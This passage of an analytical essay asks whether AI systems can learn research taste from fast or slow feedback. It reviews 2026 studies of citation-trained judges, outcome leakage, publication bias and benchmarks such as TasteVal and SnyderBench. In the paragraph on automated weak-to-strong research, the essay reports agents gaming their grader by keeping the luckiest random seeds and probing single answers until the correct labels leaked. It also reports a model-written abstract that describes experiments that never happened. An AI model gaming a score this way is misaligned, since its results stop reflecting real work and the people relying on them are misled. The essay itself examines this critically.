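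| Compute (FLOPs) | $10^{17}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the 2022 advice | 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 18 |

The choice makes a factor-of-18 difference at $10^{24}$, but a researcher who tested only the first three sizes would have seen the advantage shrink to almost nothing and concluded that the choice didn't matter for large models.

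*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues more hopefully that growing compute makes these ideas easier to spot. If nobody had invented the Transformer until now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM perhaps 100-fold, so a laboratory would need little taste to notice it. Laboratories can therefore make up for some lack of taste by waiting, but they lose the years in between. Larger runs also bring new ideas within reach, and at first only the few companies that can afford such runs will get any labels on them.

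A judge could also try to learn which kinds of idea tend to improve with scale, but she would have very few examples. Sanderson and colleagues noticed that all the compute-dependent methods they studied change the attention mechanism, though they warn that this could be a coincidence. A judge who relied on that cue would have missed the 2022 advice on parameters and data, which doesn't change attention.

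## Learning from the record of finished research

A learner who studies papers published in 2005 can see at once how each choice turned out, without waiting for projects of her own. The preprint server arXiv holds close to three million papers, while the doctoral student will finish perhaps 100 projects in her career. The argument that taste is slow to learn holds only if no faster source of labels teaches the same lesson, and the record of published papers is the best candidate for such a source. A language model can train on all of it, far more than any person could read.

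### Training a judge on citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried this in four steps:

1. They gathered 2.1 million papers posted up to the end of 2024, with their citation counts.
2. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total.
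3. They trained a language model, Scientific Judge, on the pairs. It reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning and picks a paper. The reward is 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.
4. They used a finished judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes new research ideas.

This produced 720,341 pairs. A student who sees the outcomes of three projects a year would need about 240,000 years to see as many. The comparison somewhat overstates the archive's advantage, because one paper can appear in several pairs and 83% of the pairs come from physics.

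The best judge started from a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Tong and colleagues showed it each test pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs of papers kept out of training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
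| Physics pairs, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| 160 pairs of biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| 611 pairs ranked by ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs ranked by online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge did as well on papers from 2025 as on older ones, but it generalized less well to new fields. Training on every field raised its physics score by 16.8 points, while training on computer science alone raised it by 6.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test with no special training, so a model may pick up most of this skill from general reading, or it may have memorized which papers became famous.

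These tests are easier than choosing a project. In the first one, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The ICLR test compared submissions with review scores in the top tenth to those in the bottom tenth. Someone deciding between two sensible projects has to judge much smaller differences. The judge also reads the abstracts of finished papers, which usually include the results, and a researcher choosing a direction doesn't have results yet.

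### A generator trained against the judge

Scientific Thinker receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training it wrote eight versions for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each version's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three large language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training, deciding by majority vote. The 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than its training papers.

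It is hard to say how much of this is taste. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never seen the citation data, the model still won 73.0% of the time. So most of the lead over an even split came from learning to produce ideas that a language model rates highly, and language models did the grading. No human rated the ideas and nobody carried them out. The closest human opinions are the ICLR review scores, which are for real papers, not the model's ideas.

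The abstract of one example idea in the paper describes successful experiments in mathematics, coding and science that never took place, because the model had to write as if the work were complete. One of the three language models on the panel preferred the idea partly because it was "better-branded". The panel picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but that doesn't show that it can compare imaginary results.

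In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals and compared these with what researchers in four areas went on to do. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature that a community cites, and 18% at matching its ideas. They often chose the right tasks and general methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches people pursued. Ideas that matched no human paper fared worst in blinded review by human experts, which suggests they were not brilliant ideas that researchers had missed. The models' proposals trailed real 2026 papers most in expected success. Having read the literature was evidently not enough for these models to match researchers' judgment.

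### Learning from hindsight without seeing it

Abstracts can give away a paper's results. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a language model rewrite papers on quantum algorithms as proposals, turning findings into goals. A "student" model then scored the proposals from 0 to 3 on six criteria, such as novelty and depth.

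A "teacher" model had access to each proposal's outcome, including the finished paper, later work and citations. It rewrote the student model's instructions to correct the student's mistakes. In one case the student had been treating new arrangements of known methods as wholly new, so the teacher added a rule that reserved the top novelty score for new basic elements. A screening step rejected any instruction that revealed how a particular proposal had turned out. The student then judged new proposals using the improved instructions, without access to their outcomes.

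To measure what hindsight added, Fan and colleagues compared three versions of the student on pairs of proposals. The student picked the preferred proposal 56.7% of the time with its original instructions, 53.3% with instructions revised without hindsight, and 66.7% with instructions revised with hindsight. Every score they report on this test is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that it had only 30 pairs. If so, the student got a net four more pairs right when the revision used hindsight than when it didn't. Three language models that had seen the later evidence chose the correct answers, so the test measures how well the student imitates those models.

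Fan and colleagues then adapted the system to seven quantum researchers, each of whom compared 15 pairs of proposals for training and 10 for testing. The adapted system matched their choices 69.3% of the time, weighted by the researchers' confidence, against 64.2% for the best rival method. The system already scored 68.0% before it saw any of the researchers' labels, so the labels added only 1.3 points. They helped more when a smaller language model ran the system, raising its score from 53.8% to 61.3%.

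Two of the researchers judged the same ten test pairs and chose opposite proposals in five. A judge that gave both researchers the same answers could match at most 15 of their 20 choices. After adaptation, the system predicted both researchers' choices correctly in three of the five disputed pairs. Its score rose from 4 out of 10 to 8 for one researcher and fell from 7 to 6 for the other. Fan and colleagues presented these two researchers as an illustration, so others may disagree less. Their disagreement is consistent with that of the AI safety researchers, who on first reading agreed about proposals only 53% of the time.

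If taste differs this much between experts, a single ranking learned from citations will suit some of them badly. But Fan and colleagues recorded what the researchers preferred and didn't check which preferences led to better research.

### Fame and citations in matched pairs

Finished papers provide many labels without delay, and matching them by subfield and date removes differences in citation habits. But a famous laboratory's paper can still be the more cited of its pair through cumulative advantage. Scientific Judge doesn't see authors' names, but an abstract may hint at the laboratory's fame by mentioning a well-known collaboration or an experiment that only a rich laboratory could afford.

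Tong and colleagues checked this with 541 pairs of papers from the same quarter and subfield, where the same computer science professor had worked on both papers, and 245 pairs on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so the judge learned more than which laboratories are famous and which topics are popular. But two papers by one professor can differ in their co-authors and in how fashionable their topics are, and the pairs matched by topic can have different authors.

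The judge could also predict citations well and value less well. Suppose it picks the more cited paper with probability $a$, and the more cited paper is the more valuable one with probability $x$. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge picks the more valuable paper with probability

$$ax + (1-a)(1-x).$$

With $a = 0.83$ and $x = 0.7$, this is 0.63. The 0.7 is a guess, and assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. Luck can't be detected from an abstract, so even a model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs can't learn to predict it. When a paper gets more citations than a better one through luck, the judge may well get the citations wrong and the value right. This reasoning doesn't apply to fame or fashion, which can be detected from an abstract.

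Other labels have other biases. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the tier of the journal that accepted a paper as the label. They point out that this avoids the long wait for citations and the boost that a prestigious journal gives to citation counts. But journal tier reflects the noisy judgment of a few editors and reviewers rather than that of the scientific community.

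Citations may also become a worse label as researchers use AI to write. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes tests in which eleven language models chose papers to cite. All eleven concentrated their citations on a few papers far more than random choice would, while human experts did not. A judge trained on citations from the 2030s might partly learn which papers language models tend to cite.

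### When the model has already read the outcome

Given the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, a model can predict without any research taste that many people would cite the paper, because the model's training text contains thousands of later papers that mention the Transformer. This is outcome leakage, in which a model appears to forecast a result that was already in its training data.

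*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage by comparing the model's training cut-off with the date the answer became known. If the answer was known before the cut-off, the model may be recalling it. A drop in accuracy after the cut-off doesn't prove leakage, though, because even a model with no leaked answers would do worse on later questions, since it has less information about the world in which they arise.

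Even if citation counts were removed from its training text, a model could use its familiarity with a paper as a clue to the paper's fame. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) reports that models tend to remember papers better if they are cited more often, even among 2024 papers that had almost no citations when the models' training ended. It attributes this to quality, visible authors and popular topics, which lead to both more discussion and more citations. The link was weak, with a correlation of about 0.15 for the 2024 papers in one of the models.

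Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work either, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. Limiting searches to documents from before that date also lets later information through.

Some evidence suggests that leakage is a small problem:

- *SciImpact* (2026) found that models given only titles and abstracts predicted citations about equally well for papers from every period between 2001 and 2020. If they were mostly remembering, the older papers should have been easier. But even the newest of these papers had been out for years, so the models may have read about all of them.
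- *PreScience* (2026) compared models' attempts to describe a paper's contribution in the month before and the month after their cut-offs, and the scores hardly changed. This is a weak test of outcome leakage, since a paper posted two weeks before the cut-off has had no time to become famous.
- *LLM4Impact* (2026) argues that language models can't recall citation counts because they did worse than every other method when simply asked to predict impact. However, training can bring out knowledge that a plain question doesn't.

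### A test that has to wait

In a clean test, researchers would train the model only on text and labels from before a fixed date. They would then record its predictions about later work and wait to see how that work turned out.

Tong and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, with citations counted in July 2026. Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. Alibaba had released both models by early August 2025, so neither could have memorized the test papers.

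The citation counts used for training seem to date from December 2025. By then, a 2024 paper's count partly reflected what authors were citing in autumn 2025, when the test papers came out, so the judge may have learned which topics were in fashion during the test period. Using counts from before September 2025 would have prevented this. The outcomes were also only 7 to 11 months old, and highly novel papers tend to look worse than they should for at least the first two years.

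*FAME* (2026) describes a test in which a model trains on data up to one date, predicts the impact of papers from the next two months, and then repeats this from successively later dates, over 18 months in all. This shows whether a method works in more than one period, but it also relies on impact measured soon after publication.

A method that does well on old data can do much worse on new work. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, with the better benchmark score as the label. Their small model scored 77.1% on unseen ideas from the same kinds of leaderboard and the same years. On pairs from outside language processing, from 2024 or later, it scored 45.7%, where guessing would give 25%. The second test differed in field and period, and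 it also included close pairs, which the first had excluded, so the results don't show which change caused the drop.

Training a model on finished research moves the delay in feedback from training to testing. Checking whether the model can foresee value over ten years takes ten years, and its developers will have replaced it by then. A researcher could instead train a model only on text written before 2005 and test it on the next 20 years. Much less digital text survives from before 2005, so the model would be weaker than current ones. The researcher would also know which questions had turned out to matter, and this might bias her choice of test questions.

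### The projects that left no paper

Some projects never become papers because they fail, and others because the researchers lose interest. The archive leaves out most of these projects, just as selective feedback leaves out rejected proposals. This publication bias does the most harm when it differs between research directions.

Suppose that 100 teams try one direction and 20 succeed, while 30 teams try another and 20 succeed. If every success leads to a paper and so does one failure in ten, the first direction has 28 papers, of which 71% report success, and the second has 21, of which 95% do. Both rates are higher than the true ones, 20% and 67%, but they still rank the directions correctly. Now suppose that failures in the first direction never lead to papers, perhaps because people abandon them after a week, while half of the failures in the second do. The published success rates are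 then 100% and 80%, and the worse direction looks better. More papers would not correct this, and the archive doesn't record how many teams gave up.

Benchmark results have a similar bias, because researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model on 6,000 pairs of methods, each pair from a single conference paper. It picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 later pairs. Always choosing the newer method would work fairly well on such data, but the model was about as accurate when the older method won.

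They also tested it on 35 projects that researchers had carried out for another study and never released, and it scored 63.6%. These projects are the closest we have to a sample of unpublished work, although other researchers had already selected which ideas to run. The test is small, so the drop from 77% may be partly chance, but a drop is what we would expect from publication bias.

### Records that keep the failures

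A laboratory's complete experiment logs include the failures that journals leave out, but companies rarely share them. The closest available test is *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities. They assembled 2,653 records of machine learning experiments, including changes that made results worse. The experiments took about 172,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $340,000 at $2 an hour.

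They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5, to predict how much each proposed change would help, with and without records of earlier results from the same setting. The rank correlation between its predictions and the real results, averaged over five settings, was 0.51 without the records and 0.77 with them. In one setting they tried 13 language models, and the worst one with records predicted better than the best one without.

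Records from other settings also helped, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, but they can mislead. For example, one proposed change was a variant of an optimizer called Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple method that copied the most similar past results predicted an improvement. The change hurt performance because the new setting already used Muon. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

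These labels all concern quick-feedback choices, such as a new learning rate or a different mixture of training data. A laboratory could keep the same kind of log for slow choices by recording every project it considered, why it started or dropped each one, and what eventually came of it. Even if it finished 50 projects a year, it would take almost three years to collect the 137 needed to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 20% one, and would then have to wait for the last outcomes.

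## Whether AI systems judge quick-feedback choices better than slow ones

If AI systems learn research taste from outcomes, they should first get good at choices whose results come back within hours, such as which experiment to run next, and only later, if at all, at choosing research directions. Several tests published in 2026 bear on this prediction.

### Choosing experiments against a score

*TasteVal*, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, tests choices that get quick feedback. It gives a model one of eight machine learning problems, in areas such as selecting pretraining data, and 40 hours on a single high-end GPU. The model decides which experiments to run and describes them in words. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results, so the model's own programming skill doesn't affect its result. The model sees a score on validation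 data after each experiment, and its final result is based on a hidden test score.

The benchmark compares the models with 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same budgets and coding agent as the models but no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A compute multiplier of 2 means that a model matches that attempt's score in half the time.

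The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

AI agents have also done well on a safety problem scored by a single metric. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

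The agents had more time, since they worked 800 hours in total and two people have only 336 hours in a week, including nights. They could also submit answers for grading as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. But their best method also worked on maths and coding data not used to develop it, so cheating doesn't explain the whole gain. When Anthropic tried another of their top methods on a larger model with its production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

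### Faster progress or better results

*TasteVal* also reports how good each model's final result is, however much compute it used. On this measure, where a weak baseline scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, the leading models have improved twofold about every 14.6 months since 2023. This trend did not detectably accelerate in December 2025.

Both trends can be right if extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose that an expert's score after $h$ of the 40 hours is

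$$\left(\frac{h}{40}\right)^{0.2}.$$

A model that scores 15% higher than the expert at every hour reaches the expert's final score after about 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. Under this curve, doubling the multiplier every 3 months means doubling the final score about every 15 months. The multiplier of 2.3 would put the final score only about 18% above the expert's.

This might also explain some of the sudden acceleration. Weaker models finish with scores that an expert passes in the first few hours, when scores rise steeply. The newest models finish near the expert's best score, where the expert probably improves much more slowly, so a small gain in score corresponds to many hours of expert work. The benchmark compares older models with GPT-4 instead of the expert, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

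### Taking the score away

The most direct test of whether feedback matters is to hide the score and leave the problem unchanged, which *TasteVal* did for four of its problems. The models knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and they had no validation data. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Both drops are in the direction the feedback argument predicts, but with four problems neither is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the version without a score, so their results might have dropped just as much. Both models built their own test sets to replace the missing feedback. Opus 5 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

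### Choosing where to look

Agents did worse when they had to choose their own research directions, even with a metric. Wen and colleagues compared a team whose agents each started with a different direction to one whose agents chose for themselves. The first team improved faster and ended with a higher score. Agents in the second team soon settled on the same few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions.

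However, the human researchers were not very good at choosing directions either, since the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste only means picking directions with good results, agents may need diverse directions instead of taste. Knowing in advance which direction is best matters less to a team that can try nine in five days than to a doctoral student who must commit a year to one topic.

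The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* are closer to her situation, though the agents were given the question and chose only the approach. They had six days and $3,000 of model credits. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that none could work. Both discarded their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, much as some learners abandon a good direction after one bad result. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

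These agents got quick feedback from AI reviewers, which repeatedly criticised their drafts and raised many of the flaws that the human experts later named. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults. Such reviews might eventually serve as a training reward, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can recognise a good one.

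Models also struggle to predict which research proposals experts will prefer. Baig and colleagues built their TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one after discussion. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 agreed only 48% of the time when it did little reasoning, so more reasoning seems to help.

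Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round in December 2025 without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. People had picked those two from 40, so even the middling result partly reflects human judgement.

### Better designs, weaker questions

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a political science paper, separates the quality of a question from the quality of the study that answers it. Nineteen models each proposed 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics. The paper's benchmark, SnyderBench, pairs these proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former advisor. Doctoral students and AI graders, who did not know which was which, judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study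 would teach more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. Early models often just compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Almost all the leading models that OpenAI and Anthropic released from January 2026 on produced better designs than those in Snyder's papers. They looked for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control create a fair comparison. But most still lost to Snyder's papers on the importance of their questions.

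This fits the prediction less well than it seems, because political scientists don't get quick feedback on their designs. They may wait months for reviewers' opinions and never learn whether a different design would have given a better answer. Models may have learned design from textbooks and papers, which explain in detail what makes a comparison credible. Textbooks and papers offer much less guidance on which questions are worth asking. So the gap may depend on how much of a skill people have written down, as well as how fast feedback arrives.

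The choice of Snyder as the opponent may also widen the gap. His papers probably became highly cited partly because they asked good questions, which would make his questions harder to beat. Some of the papers are decades old, and standards for design have risen since, so his designs would be easier to beat.

### Whether TasteVal measures taste

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats the *TasteVal* results as evidence that AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he now thinks self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of the benchmark and partly because of recent mathematical results that look creative. The benchmark does not test the choice of problem, according to the same article. Hall and Myers built their own test because, they say, AI research is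 a much cleaner field than theirs.

P-Zero's researchers acknowledge the omission in *TasteVal*. They also had an AI classifier check 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. None contained a component new to the literature, and most of the successful ones combined published techniques. But none of the experts' submissions contained a new component either, and 72% of them were also combinations. With one GPU for 40 hours, inventing something may bring little reward.

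Choosing the next experiment is a large part of a researcher's job, so a model that does it well arguably has some taste. The models still lacked some good habits. In the strongest human runs, people measured early on how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

The disagreement matters most for forecasts. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI might automate AI research, gives a 51% chance that improving taste could by itself make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. Substituting the benchmark's trend raises this to 88%. That calculation assumes that AI systems improve at choosing problems as quickly as they improve at choosing experiments, but under the feedback argument the two rates differ.

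Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, take the opposite view from Clark. They expect faster progress on narrow, checkable goals such as efficiency, but not explosive progress across AI research. Both worked on the case studies, and they acknowledge that they are known for this view, which could have influenced the research.

### Opinions as a measuring instrument

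The evidence for a gap is awkward to interpret because tests of quick-feedback choices use automatic scores, while tests of slow-feedback choices rely on the opinions of people or models.

| Choice | Judged by | Size of the test | Best AI systems against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next experiment (*TasteVal*) | Test score | 8 problems | Ahead |
| Training method (Wen and colleagues) | Test score | 1 main problem | Ahead |
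| Study design (Hall and Myers) | Opinion | 1 scholar's papers | Ahead |
| Research question (Hall and Myers) | Opinion | 1 scholar's papers | Mostly behind |
| Approach to a set question (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) | Opinion | 2 questions | Behind |
| Preferred proposal (Baig and colleagues) | Opinion | 92 pairs | Behind |

If SnyderBench's graders had picked at random, the models' questions would have won half the time. Most models did worse than that, so noise in these opinions can't explain the whole gap. But Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among their human graders about the quality of questions, so the losses are hard to interpret. They wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person asked it. Graders who did not know the author could favour human questions for that reason only if they recognised a human style.

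The noise in the TASTE labels can be estimated roughly. Suppose that each researcher picks the better of two proposals with the same probability $r$ and that their errors are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2,$$

which equals 0.77 when $r$ is about 0.87. Under the same assumptions, Fable 5's 60% agreement means that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. Allowing for noise therefore raises the model's accuracy slightly and leaves a gap of more than 20 points.

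Shared bias is harder to rule out. If researchers in one community favour the same fashionable techniques, they will agree with one another, and a model with better judgement would score badly. Nobody has carried out the benchmark's 50 proposals to see which work. Experiments could settle some of the disagreements, since Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of them to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, which is not something an experiment can resolve.

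### Neglect, stamina and small samples

The gap may exist because AI companies have put little effort into training models to choose problems. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about feedback, because a company can't train on a reward it doesn't have, so it has good reason to neglect the skill. If neglect is the cause, a modest supply of labels should close much of the gap. Models trained on citation counts quickly got better at predicting citations, but predicting citations isn't the same as choosing valuable problems. *TasteVal* notes that companies may not be training directly for experimental taste either, so the gains on choices with quick feedback may be a by-product of general progress.

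The agents may also do badly on long projects for reasons unrelated to taste. In the two case studies, both agents broke the page limit and left more than half of their model credits unspent. An agent that loses track of its instructions over six days could write a bad paper even if its first ideas were reasonable, as these agents' ideas were. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or could not abandon an early conclusion.

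The samples on the slow side are also too small to show much. Before the case studies, the median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that was right, two rejections in a row would happen 49% of the time, and it would take nine in a row to make a 30% chance implausible at the usual 5% level. The quick side has a similar problem. *TasteVal*'s multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from one problem to another, so its intervals for single models are wide, and it expresses more confidence in the trend.

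### Results that would count against the prediction

The prediction that AI systems will learn to choose directions "later, if at all" is consistent with any number of failures, so success would be the informative result. On SnyderBench, success would mean that models not trained to choose questions start beating Snyder's questions, with graders who agree about which questions are better. In the case studies, it would mean that agents get papers accepted about as often as human researchers do, over dozens of unpublished questions, by reviewers who do not know the author. The team behind the case studies plans to test newer models on a larger set of papers. If the agents succeeded there without special training, slow feedback would not be the obstacle it appears to be.

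The experts could also attempt the *TasteVal* problems with the score hidden. If their results fell as much as the models' did, the drop would be because the problems are harder without a score, not because AI systems depend especially on scores.

None of these tests shows that the models learned to choose experiments from feedback. They may have learned to do so from reading, as they may have learned research design in political science. To find out, a developer could train one copy of a model on the results of thousands of experiments and another copy only on descriptions of those experiments, and compare them on new problems. If the second did as well as the first, the speed of feedback would explain much less about research taste than the argument implies.
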